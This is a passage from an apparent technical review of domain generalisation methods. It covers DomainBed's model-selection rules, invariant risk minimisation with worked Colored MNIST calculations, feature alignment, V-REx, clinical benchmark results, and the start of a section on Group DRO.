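Almost all of the difference between 52% and 70% comes from the reversed domain. IRM reached 65.2% there with oracle selection, so at least one of its 20 settings must have produced a network that relied mostly on shape. Training-domain validation could not have selected that network, because it would score about 75% on the validation data, while a colour classifier scores 85%. More validation images from the same two domains would only have made the wrong choice more certain. Plain training produced no comparably good network, and even with oracle selection it reached only 30.0% on the reversed domain, which is worse than random guessing.

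The 70.2% therefore shows that IRM can learn the right thing on this dataset, but not that a developer could obtain such a network in practice, because oracle selection requires labelled images from the reversed domain. Anyone who had enough of these images could add them to the training data instead. In the first two rows, where training includes the reversed domain, plain training reaches about 73%.

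Leave-one-domain-out validation does worse still. When the 90% domain is hidden, only two domains remain, so each trial network trains on one and is tested on the other. The relationship between colour and label reverses between them, so a network that has learned colour scores well below the 50% it would get by learning nothing. This method can therefore favour settings under which the network hardly learns, which is probably why plain training fell from 72.7% to 46.0% on this domain. Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of the drop in plain training's overall average, from 67.0% to 63.8%.

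The choice of selection rule makes less difference on the other datasets. Compared with training-domain validation, oracle selection raised plain training's accuracy by 5.5 points on Terra Incognita and 1.4 on PACS, and changed it by at most 0.4 points elsewhere. The gain on Terra Incognita suggests that a better rule could raise accuracy on a realistic problem, where the backgrounds at the training locations can make validation misleading, much as colour does.

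### Why plain training does so well

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their baseline was stronger than earlier ones because they used a larger network, altered the training images at random (data augmentation), tuned the settings carefully and, for Rotated MNIST, used all the digits. In the published version they measured two of these effects on five datasets. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 added 3.7 points on average, far more than any specialised method did. Augmentation added 0.5 points on average, with a gain of about five points on Terra Incognita and a loss of about one on Office-Home. The networks' ImageNet pretraining had already used augmentation, so they probably had part of its benefit from the start.

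As in the street-scene benchmark, the choice of network can therefore matter more than the choice of method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on unseen domains depends mainly on the network's ImageNet accuracy.

Selection rules also explain why so many methods score about the same as plain training. Most methods add a penalty to the usual loss, and they become plain training when the penalty's weight is near zero. A strong penalty often reduces accuracy on the training domains, so a search that judges settings by that accuracy will tend to choose a weak one. An equal score could then mean either that the method does not help or that the selection rule missed the settings at which it does.

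The selection rule clearly caused IRM's low score on Colored MNIST, but the methods themselves are the more likely explanation for the results on the other six datasets. Even with oracle selection, CORAL averages only about 0.3 points above plain training on those six, and IRM about 1.8 points below it. Wider searches might have found better settings, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that running more than 20 trials did not significantly improve their results.

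### Later gains under the same rules

One reply to DomainBed is that a method can bring its own selection rule and still use no test data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, blame the low scores on datasets like Colored MNIST largely on the validation data, which contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Their remedy has three steps:

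1. Train a network to predict which domain an image comes from, given the image and its class label. Its internal features should record whatever varies between domains for a given class, which here is colour.
2. For each validation image, find the image from the other class whose features are most similar, and add it to the validation set. A red digit of one class thus gets a red partner from the other.
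3. Do the same for the training batches, then train as usual and choose the settings on the rebalanced validation set.

If the matching works perfectly, colour predicts the label correctly for only half of the rebalanced images, while shape still does so for 75%, so the shape classifier now scores higher in validation. Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.2% on Colored MNIST, including 69.7% on the reversed domain, using only validation data from the training domains. This is far above the 52% for plain training, but both the rebalanced training batches and the selection rule contribute to the gain.

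The method instead assumes that the classifier should not rely on anything that varies between the training domains once the class is fixed. It also requires the spurious correlation to vary between those domains. If colour matched the label for 90% of images in both training domains, colour would not help to predict the domain, so step 1 would not train the features to record it.

Other work reports gains on ordinary benchmarks. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, change the optimiser, the procedure that updates the network's parameters, so that a small group of parameters cannot dominate training. They report that it beat established optimisers on five of DomainBed's datasets and improved several existing methods. Their theory rests on a ratio that measures how much one update lowers the loss on fresh data compared with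 the training data:

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_{\text{fresh}}]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_{\text{train}}]}.$$

In the definition, both sets of data come from the same distribution, so the theory concerns ordinary generalisation. The support for applying it to unseen domains comes from experiments. This fits the view that whatever improves accuracy on familiar data tends to help on unfamiliar data too.

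DomainBed's rules are still in use. For its tests on Colored MNIST, PACS and Office-Home, *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) samples 20 settings, runs each with three random seeds and reports only training-domain validation. How to choose a checkpoint is still a research problem. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares selection rules on 540 training runs with 51 checkpoints each. Selection rules have their own settings, and this study developed part of its rule on PACS before applying it to Office-Home and Terra Incognita.

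### Scores in 2026

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports recent figures under training-domain validation, and the table shows a selection of them. Fishr makes the variance of the training gradients similar across domains, and SAGM looks for parameters around which the loss stays low. DeiT-S/16 is a small vision transformer, a different kind of network from a ResNet.

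| Method | Network | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 43.8% | 39.2% | 58.1% |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 41.7% | 60.8% |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 69.4% | 48.8% | 43.2% | 61.9% |
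| Plain training | DeiT-S/16 | 86.2% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 61.9% |

SAGM beats plain training on all four datasets, by 2.1 points on average, so the one-point limit of 2020 no longer holds here. But the same method's accuracy can differ by more than 2.1 points between studies. In the first version of DomainBed, CORAL averaged 60.7% on these four datasets and IRM 58.7%, about 2.6 and 6.5 points above the newer figures. Plain training differs by only 0.6 points. Some difference in tuning or implementation must have lowered the older specialised methods' scores, so a comparison based only on the newer figures would understate how well those methods can do.

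Replacing the network with a transformer while keeping plain training raises the average as much as SAGM does. The changes are spread differently across datasets, however, with the transformer gaining almost six points on DomainNet and losing about five on Terra Incognita.

Whether a new method helps can also depend on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) freezes a pretrained network and trains only what comes after it, so that differences in accuracy reflect the training objective. In this set-up, its method has the best average accuracy on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, by roughly two to four points. However, freezing lowers the baseline considerably, to an average of 62.2% for plain training on PACS. In a check that trained the whole ResNet-18 and held out photos for testing, the new method reached 95.0%, plain training 95.1% and IRM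 95.2%. Photos are the easiest PACS domain for a pretrained network and leave little room for improvement, so this check cannot rule out a gain on sketches or cartoons.

### Video, sound and vibration

DomainBed contains only images. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result holds for models that combine several kinds of signal. They compared plain training with eight specialised methods on six datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and 10 random alternatives, chose one configuration by training-domain validation, and retrained it with two more random seeds. They trained 7,402 networks in total.

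EPIC-Kitchens shows cooking actions in three kitchens, and HAC shows the same seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. In HUST Motor, the network diagnoses motor faults from vibration and sound, and each domain is a different operating condition. In the last three datasets, the network judges whether people speaking in videos express positive or negative sentiment. The table compares plain training with the best specialised method in each case, and with a network trained on labelled data from the test domain.

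| Task and signals | Plain training | Best specialised method | Gain in points | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and audio | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 5.1 | 71.1% |
| HAC, video and audio | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 2.0 | 92.8% |
| HUST Motor, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 8.3 | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, audio and text | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 1.0 | 75.2% |

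Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over plain training. This fits the results on sentiment analysis and on HAC, where the accuracies of both methods have a standard deviation of more than a point between seeds. But gains of eight points on motor faults and five on EPIC-Kitchens are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Picking the best of eight methods by their test scores exaggerates the gains somewhat, but is unlikely to explain all of them. The study has ten comparisons with plain training, counting each combination of signals separately, and three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) have a higher mean accuracy than plain training in all ten.

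However, a developer could not easily tell in advance which method to use, or whether it would still help with another network. MBCD is the best method on EPIC-Kitchens with video and audio, but the worst on HUST Motor, where it falls below plain training. When Dong and colleagues repeated the tests on EPIC-Kitchens and HAC with transformers in place of the original networks, MOOSA fell below plain training on both, and the largest gain by any of the four specialised methods they retested was 1.5 points. The 2020 finding therefore holds only partly for multimodal data, because specialised methods sometimes help a good deal but none does so reliably.

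The rankings also change when a sensor is faulty. On HAC, blurring the video lowered the methods' scores by 8 to 13 points, and SimMMDG dropped from second on clean data to seventh. Removing the video lowered scores by 36 to 44 points.

The last column of the table shows how much the methods could still improve. On HAC, the best method is almost 22 points below a network trained on the test domain, so the gap is not simply due to the hidden domains being harder to classify. Part of it may be impossible to close without labelled data from the test domain, but more varied training data can make a large difference. On HUST Motor, networks trained under one operating condition scored between 2% and 18% under another. When Dong and colleagues added data from the two remaining conditions, every method scored above 70% on the same test, including plain training at 77%.

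## Methods that look for what stays the same across domains

Developers who cannot collect data from more domains can still try to learn from the differences between the ones they have. Plain training does not use these differences. The methods in this section use the domain labels to find something that stays the same in every training domain, and train the network to rely on it in the hope that it will also hold in the test domain. Depending on the method, what stays the same is the distribution of the network's features, the best classifier for those features, or the size of the loss.

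### Making the domains look alike

A neural network classifier consists of a feature extractor $\Phi$, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h = \Phi(x)$, and a final classifier $w$, which turns those numbers into a label. Feature alignment trains the extractor to produce the same distribution of features in every domain.

The usual justification is the bound by Ben-David and colleagues that the previous section mentioned. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give it in this form:

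$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(w\circ\Phi) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(w\circ\Phi) + D(\Phi) + J(\Phi).$$

$D$ is the distance between the feature distributions of the two domains. $J$ is the joint error, the lowest total error that any single classifier using these features could have on the two domains. If the training error is 5%, the distance is 0.10 and the joint error is 0.04, the test error is at most 19%.

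Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, describe three methods that reduce the distance. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) adds a second classifier $g$, which learns to predict the domain from the features. The feature extractor learns to make that prediction fail while keeping the label easy to predict:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{g}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[L^{\text{label}}_i(w\circ\Phi) - \lambda\,L^{\text{domain}}_i(g\circ\Phi)\Big].$$

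Here $L_i$ is the average loss in domain $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. If $g$ does no better than guessing, the features no longer contain domain information that a classifier of that kind can use.

CORAL (correlation alignment) computes the covariance matrix $C_i$ of the features in each domain, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. It then penalises the squared differences $\|C_i - C_j\|^2$ between domains, without using a second classifier. The DomainBed version also matches the feature means.

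MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares whole distributions through a similarity function $k$, which is close to 1 for similar feature vectors and close to 0 for very different ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(h_i,h_i') + \mathbb{E}\,k(h_j,h_j') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(h_i,h_j).$$

The expression is zero when features from different domains are, on average, as similar as features from the same domain. MMD can detect differences that CORAL misses. Suppose a feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, in one domain. In another, it is 0 for three quarters of images, $+2$ for an eighth and $-2$ for an eighth. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains, so CORAL's penalty is zero, but MMD with a suitable $k$ is positive.

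In domain adaptation, developers can align the training features with those of unlabelled test images. In domain generalisation, they have no test images during training, so they can only align the features of the training domains with each other, which doesn't necessarily bring the test domain's features any closer to theirs.

### Why alignment fails when class frequencies differ

Suppose 50% of cases are positive at one hospital and 90% at another, and the hospitals are otherwise identical. If the features have the same distribution at both, every classifier that uses them predicts "positive" equally often at both. A classifier that is perfect at the first hospital therefore predicts "positive" for 50% of the cases at the second. At best, all of those predictions are correct and it also classifies the 10% of cases that are negative correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. Plain training could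 have produced a classifier that was perfect at both. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same example but give the limit as 20%, which appears to be a mistake.

More generally, the share of positive predictions in a domain can differ from the true share $\pi_i$ by no more than the error rate, so with fully aligned features

$$\mathrm{err}_1 + \mathrm{err}_2 \;\ge\; |\pi_1 - \pi_2|.$$

In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the pneumonia rates were 34.2% and 1.2%, so with perfect alignment the two error rates would add up to at least 33.0 points. Calling every patient healthy, without using the images at all, gives a total of 35.4 points. The total under perfect alignment could therefore be at most 2.4 points lower. In the bound, alignment would reduce $D$ to zero but raise $J$ to at least 0.33.

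C-DANN avoids this problem by matching features within each class. It has one domain classifier per class and another for all the features, with every class weighted equally. But it fails if the mix of cases within a class changes between domains. If 80% of pneumonia cases are severe at one hospital and 20% at another, the features can match only by hiding severity, even though severe cases are easier to recognise. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a version of this for inputs with a finite number of values and random label errors. If only the frequencies of the inputs change between domains, class-by-class matching almost always rules out every useful set of features, even though the original inputs would work.

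### Stable causes

A second group of methods lets the distribution of the features change, but requires their relation to the label to stay the same. The idea comes from causal inference. If certain causes always produce an outcome by the same mechanism, an equation that predicts the outcome from those causes should work in every domain, however the other variables change.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a cause $X_1$, an outcome $Y$ and an effect $X_2$:

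$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions of $Y$ are then:

| Inputs used | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| Effect only | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

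Only the equation based on the cause is the same in both domains. Plain training would still rely mostly on the effect, because the effect predicts the outcome more accurately in both. If $X_2$ came from a sensor that broke in the test domain and always read 1,000, the equations with both inputs would predict values above 900 for an outcome that is usually within about 10 of zero.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this reasoning into a method, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. It fits a regression for every subset of the inputs and looks for subsets whose prediction errors have the same distribution in all domains. The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. The method also needs inputs that can themselves be causes, such as age or blood pressure, which rules out individual pixels.

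Even in the example above, the method would reject the correct equation, because the variance of its errors is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Feature alignment would reject it too, because the variance of $X_1$ doubles.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for images and other complex inputs, has a weaker requirement. The network has to learn features for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training domain. With $R_i$ for the expected loss in domain $i$, the objective is

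$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d} R_i(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_i(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

For common losses, this means that the average label for a given value of the features is the same in every domain. The distribution of the features and the amount of noise in the labels may still differ between domains.

The objective has two levels. To test a single set of features, one has to find the best classifier for each domain separately, and then repeat this every time the features change. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty that needs only one level:

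1. Start from the plain loss and add a term that grows as $w$ gets further from being the best classifier in each domain. The obvious choice, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier, behaves badly. In the example above it jumps suddenly as the weight on $X_2$ reaches zero, which is the correct solution. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ changes smoothly and is zero when $w$ is best.
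2. Fix the classifier. Halving the features and doubling the classifier leaves every prediction unchanged, so training could use such rescaling to shrink the penalty without changing what the network predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore set $w$ to the number 1 and let $\Phi$ produce the prediction directly.

The practical objective, IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[R_i(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R_i(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

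The gradient shows whether multiplying all the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in domain $i$. If it would, the best classifier for that domain differs from the current one.

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRM on artificial data with 10 causes and 10 effects, in eight versions that varied the noise and mixed or hid some of the variables. In all eight, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than invariant causal prediction or plain training, and its lead over plain training was usually wide.

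### Colored MNIST worked through

Colored MNIST, which the previous section used to compare selection rules, comes from the same work. Digits 0–4 form one class and 5–9 the other. Shape matches the recorded label for 75% of images in every domain. Colour matches it for 90% and 80% of images in the two training domains, but for only 10% in the test domain. The following table shows how the two cues combine.

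| | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shape and colour right | 67.5% | 60.0% | 7.5% |
| Only shape right | 7.5% | 15.0% | 67.5% |
| Only colour right | 22.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Both wrong | 2.5% | 5.0% | 22.5% |

Following colour gives the lowest training error because, when only one cue is right, it is more often colour. Colour also gives a lower logarithmic loss than shape, and this is the loss that networks usually minimise in training. It is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In the pooled data, the best classifier that uses only colour gives 85% to the class that the colour indicates, and its average loss is 0.423. The best one that uses only shape gives 75% to the class that the shape indicates, and its average loss is 0.562.

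The IRM penalty depends on whether the classifier's confidence is right in each domain separately. The colour classifier's output is $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$ in favour of the class that the colour indicates. If colour is right in a share $p_i$ of cases, the gradient in domain $i$ is

$$1.73\times(0.85 - p_i),$$

which is $-0.087$ in the first training domain and $+0.087$ in the second. The classifier is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second, and no single multiplier corrects both. For the shape classifier the gradient is $1.10\times(0.75 - 0.75) = 0$ in both domains.

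Summed over the two domains, the colour classifier's loss is 0.845 and its penalty (the sum of squared gradients) is 0.0150. The shape classifier's loss is 1.125 and its penalty is zero, so its IRMv1 objective is lower only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. A network that combines the two cues in the best way for the pooled data has a lower loss than the colour classifier, 0.709, and a smaller penalty, 0.0067. The shape classifier has a lower objective than this network only if $\lambda$ is above about 62, and with a smaller $\lambda$ the network will continue to use colour.

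Arjovsky and colleagues ran each method ten times. Plain training averaged 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. IRM averaged 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grey images reached 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% limit for shape alone. IRM therefore achieved most of the improvement in test accuracy that came from removing the colour by hand. However, as the previous section showed, a developer could not have selected such a network by its accuracy on the training domains.

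Colored MNIST is an easy case for invariance in some respects. The digits and class frequencies are the same in every domain, so matching features within each class could in principle solve it equally well, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. It also has only one spurious feature, and the reliability of that feature differs between the two training domains.

### Equal losses

V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises differences in the loss itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues write its objective as

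$$\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} R_i(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_d(f)\big).$$

On Colored MNIST, the colour classifier's loss is 0.336 in the first training domain and 0.509 in the second, so the variance is 0.0075. The shape classifier's loss is 0.562 in both, so a strong enough penalty again favours the shape classifier.

Equal losses are a sensible goal only if the domains are equally hard. If one hospital's scans are blurred, a classifier that relies on the lungs will have a higher loss there, and V-REx will penalise the difference. Training could even reduce the variance by making the classifier worse on the sharp scans. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive V-REx and feature alignment from the same assumption, that the features that determine the label have the same distribution in every domain.

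The table sets out what each method holds fixed, and a change between domains that can make it reject a good classifier.

| Method | What has to be the same in every domain | A change that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| DANN, CORAL, MMD | The distribution of the features | Different class frequencies |
| C-DANN | The distribution of the features within each class | A different mix of cases within a class |
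| Invariant causal prediction | The distribution of the prediction errors | Noisier outcomes |
| IRM | The best classifier for the features | A different relation between the useful features and the label |
| V-REx | The loss | Some domains being harder |

### How many domains invariance needs

Two training domains were enough for colour, but theory suggests that more complex data need many more. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models that requires about $D - r + D/r$ sufficiently different training domains, where $D$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the number of dimensions in the learned features. For $D = 100$ and $r = 10$, that is 100 domains. They could not extend the proof to non-linear networks, and they considered the requirement pessimistic because two domains had often been enough in their experiments.

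In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found a simpler condition for IRM to work, using a model of the data in which every input combines stable features with $q$ spurious ones. The spurious features follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label and the domain. When the inputs are a linear combination of these features, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more than $q$ training domains. With $q$ or fewer, the best solution to the IRM objective generally uses spurious features, because some mixture of them appears stable across those domains.

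An example with two spurious features shows how this happens. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature equals the label times the mean in the table, plus noise with variance 1.

| Domain | Mean of first feature | Mean of second feature | Accuracy of first | Accuracy of second | Accuracy of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 1.0 | 0.2 | 84% | 58% | 80% |
| Second training domain | 0.2 | 1.0 | 58% | 84% | 80% |
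| Test domain | −1.0 | −0.2 | 16% | 42% | 20% |

Each feature is obviously unreliable on its own, but their sum is equally accurate in both training domains and has the same best classifier in both. IRM therefore does not penalise the sum. Using it lowers the training loss, but it fails in the test domain. A third training domain in which both means were 0.2 would expose the problem, because the sum's accuracy would fall to 61% there and no other mixture of the two features would be stable across all three domains.

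The condition is also consistent with the success on Colored MNIST, which has two training domains and one spurious feature. Photographs have far more spurious features, including vegetation, light, camera and time of day, but most benchmarks have between three and five training domains. The question of how many environments are needed also arises for learned rewards, as a later section explains.

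For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs like those in training, and all features, including spurious ones, on other inputs. Its IRM penalty is almost the same as that of a predictor that always uses only stable features. With 1,000 spurious features and one choice of the boundary between the two regions, it uses spurious features on at most about 3 in 100 trillion training inputs. In a test domain far enough from the training domains, it makes the same predictions as a model from plain training on almost every input. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, it can be wrong more than 95% of the time. V-REx and similar methods have the same weakness.

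This result shows that a low penalty does not guarantee invariance, but it does not show that training would produce such a predictor. Ordinary networks may be biased towards simpler rules that do not switch between regions. The IRM objective does not include this bias, so any reason to expect it must come from how networks learn.

Training on more domains can't make up for content that none of them contain. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a predictor is optimal in the test domain if it relies only on the features that determine the label, it has the lowest possible training loss, and every value of those features in the test domain also appeared in training. An invariant classifier might recognise a disease it was trained on in images from a new scanner, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a form of the disease absent from its training data.

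### When the practical penalty misses the invariant solution

IRMv1 can also fail on problems that the original two-level objective would solve. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that this happens even on very simple problems modelled on the examples used to motivate IRM, and that IRMv1 can then generalise worse than plain training. IRMv1's penalty only tests whether multiplying the output by a constant would help, whereas the full objective allows any change to the classifier.

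A variant of Colored MNIST shows the difference. Let the label $Y$, the shape $S$ and the colour $C$ each be $+1$ or $-1$. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every domain, and colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. Take predictions of the form $f = aS + bC$ and the squared error $(f - Y)^2$. The IRMv1 penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ in both training domains. With $c_i$ for the average of $CY$ in domain $i$, this condition is

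$$a^2 + b^2 + 1.6\,ab\,c_i = 0.8\,a + b\,c_i.$$

One solution is $f = 0.8S$, which ignores colour. Another is $a = 0.625$ and $b = 0.331$, which makes the terms with $c_i$ cancel, so the penalty is zero however reliable colour is. But this $f$ contains colour, so the right answer for a given value of $f$ still depends on the domain.

| Predictor | Squared error, first training domain | Squared error, second training domain | Squared error if colour matches 10% of the time |
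|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only, 0.8S | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Zero penalty, but uses colour | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Plain training | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

IRMv1 would select the second predictor over the first, because both have zero penalty and the second has a lower training error. A larger $\lambda$ would not help. The second predictor relies on colour more than plain training does (0.331 against 0.246) and has a larger error in the test domain. In the squared-error version of the original Colored MNIST, where shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, the corresponding equations have no solution of this kind.

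Researchers have tried to repair IRM in several ways. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* treats the domains as players in a game who take turns improving their own classifiers. It reports accuracy similar to or better than the original's, with much less variation between runs. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, combine existing methods with weights that make rare pairings of stable and spurious features count for more, and report gains for various methods. To estimate the weights, they have to identify the spurious features, which they do by clustering. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the IRM principle to learning without labels. These efforts have not made IRM a strong method on the standard image benchmarks, where it was still well below plain training in the 2026 comparison described in the previous section.

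### Where the errors arise

A low score in a test domain does not show which part of the network failed. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues divide the test error into four parts by training new final classifiers on the network's features. The figures in this example are invented:

1. The network's error on the training domains is 2%. This part is underfitting.
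2. A new classifier, trained on labelled test features, has a test error of 8%. The extra 6 points arise because the features do not separate the classes well in the test domain.
3. A single classifier, trained on features from both the training and test domains, has a test error of 11%. The extra 3 points arise because the two sets of domains need different classifiers.
4. The original classifier has a test error of 29%. The remaining 18 points arise because training did not find the classifier that would have worked for both.

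Galstyan and colleagues applied this to two datasets. The first was a different version of coloured digits, with five domains and a separate random set of colours in each. With most methods, and even plain training, the features no longer showed which training domain an image came from, but they still clearly distinguished the unseen domains. Error on unseen domains was usually above 80%. The exception was an alignment method that penalises statistical dependence between features and domain. At one penalty strength, it made all the domains look alike and cut the error on unseen domains to 9%, but a stronger penalty increased the error on the training domains.

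On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals, similarity between the domains' features did not correlate with accuracy on unseen hospitals. For the better models, the largest part of the error on unseen hospitals came from features that did not separate tumour from healthy tissue. Training had made features from different hospitals more alike, but had also removed information that would have helped at a new hospital.

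They then froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the final classifier. Plain training had a test error of 7.7%, or 7.0% without weight decay (a common penalty on large weights), compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. IRM had an error of 8.1% on the same frozen features, no improvement on plain training. The network trained from scratch had a different architecture, so freezing may not explain the whole drop from 28.7%. The test also covers only one hospital, and at the hospital used for validation the error fell by much less, from 16.4% to 13.8%, or 9.7% without weight decay.

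### Hospital data with and without an added shortcut

Testing on clinical data comes closer to the problem that invariance is meant to solve. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared plain training with seven specialised methods on chest X-rays and intensive-care records.

For the X-rays, they trained on two American collections and tested on PadChest, which comes from outside the United States. In detecting pneumonia, plain training had an AUC of 0.718, IRM 0.711, V-REx 0.719 and CORAL 0.756. A network trained on PadChest itself reached 0.841. When the networks had to predict eight diagnoses at once, CORAL lost its advantage, scoring 0.855 compared with 0.862 for plain training.

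In the intensive-care records, the task was to predict from a patient's first 48 hours whether they would die in hospital. The networks were trained on data from three US regions and tested on data from the South. Without any changes to the data, plain training gave an AUC of 0.879 on the South, at least as high as that of a network trained on the South itself, so there was no shift for the specialised methods to overcome.

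Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues then created one by adding an input that copied the true outcome except for a certain share of patients, for whom it was wrong. In the South, it was wrong for 90% of patients. The table shows the AUC there for different average error rates in the training regions. IGA, one of the added methods, penalises differences between the domains' gradients.

| Average error rate of the added input in training | How settings were chosen | Plain training | IRM | V-REx | CORAL | IGA |
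|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.349 | 0.359 | 0.400 |
| 30% | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.709 | 0.726 |
| 50% | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.869 |
| 10% | Separate validation domain | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.612 | 0.689 | 0.683 |

The specialised methods clearly beat plain training only in the first row, where the added input predicted the outcome almost perfectly in training. Even there, all of them ranked patients worse than chance, and deleting the input would have restored an AUC of about 0.88. Choosing the settings on a separate domain, where the added input was wrong half the time, improved plain training by 0.373, while the largest gain from any specialised method in the first row was 0.095.

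They also tested a more realistic bias by changing which patients the data included. In the training regions, between 60% and 80% of the men died but at most 15% of the women, while in the South 10% of the men and 50% of the women died. The networks did not receive the patient's sex but could partly infer it from other measurements. Plain training had an AUC of 0.766 and the best specialised method 0.782, a difference within the variation between runs.

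Greater differences between the training regions helped more consistently. In another test, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues added noise correlated with the outcome to the patients' recorded weight, and reversed the correlation in the South. When they varied the strength of this correlation more between the training regions, keeping its average the same, AUC rose from 0.388 to 0.556 for plain training and from 0.418 to 0.655 for RVP, a close relative of V-REx that penalises the standard deviation of the losses. RVP gained more, but plain training also gained a good deal without using the domain labels.

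## Methods that reweight, alter or rehearse on the training domains

The methods in this section change how a network trains on its training domains, whereas invariance penalties restrict what it may learn from them. Some give more weight to the domains where the network does worst, some alter the training images, and some simulate transfer from one training domain to another.

### Giving the worst domain more weight

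With plain training, a network can accept a high loss in a small domain in exchange for slightly lower losses in large ones. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the largest loss instead of the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups, which can be whole domains or smaller subsets. With $R_g(\theta)$ for the average loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on group $g$, the objective is

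$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; R_g(\theta).$$

Training only on the group that is currently worst can be unstable, because the worst group keeps changing. Their algorithm therefore keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and adjusts the weights gradually. In a simplified form that uses every group at once, it repeats two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta R_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta R_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla R_g(\theta).$$

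The following table shows one update of the weights for three hospitals, with $\eta = 1$.

| Hospital | Loss | Old weight | Exponential of the loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.27 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.33 | 3.32 | 0.54 |

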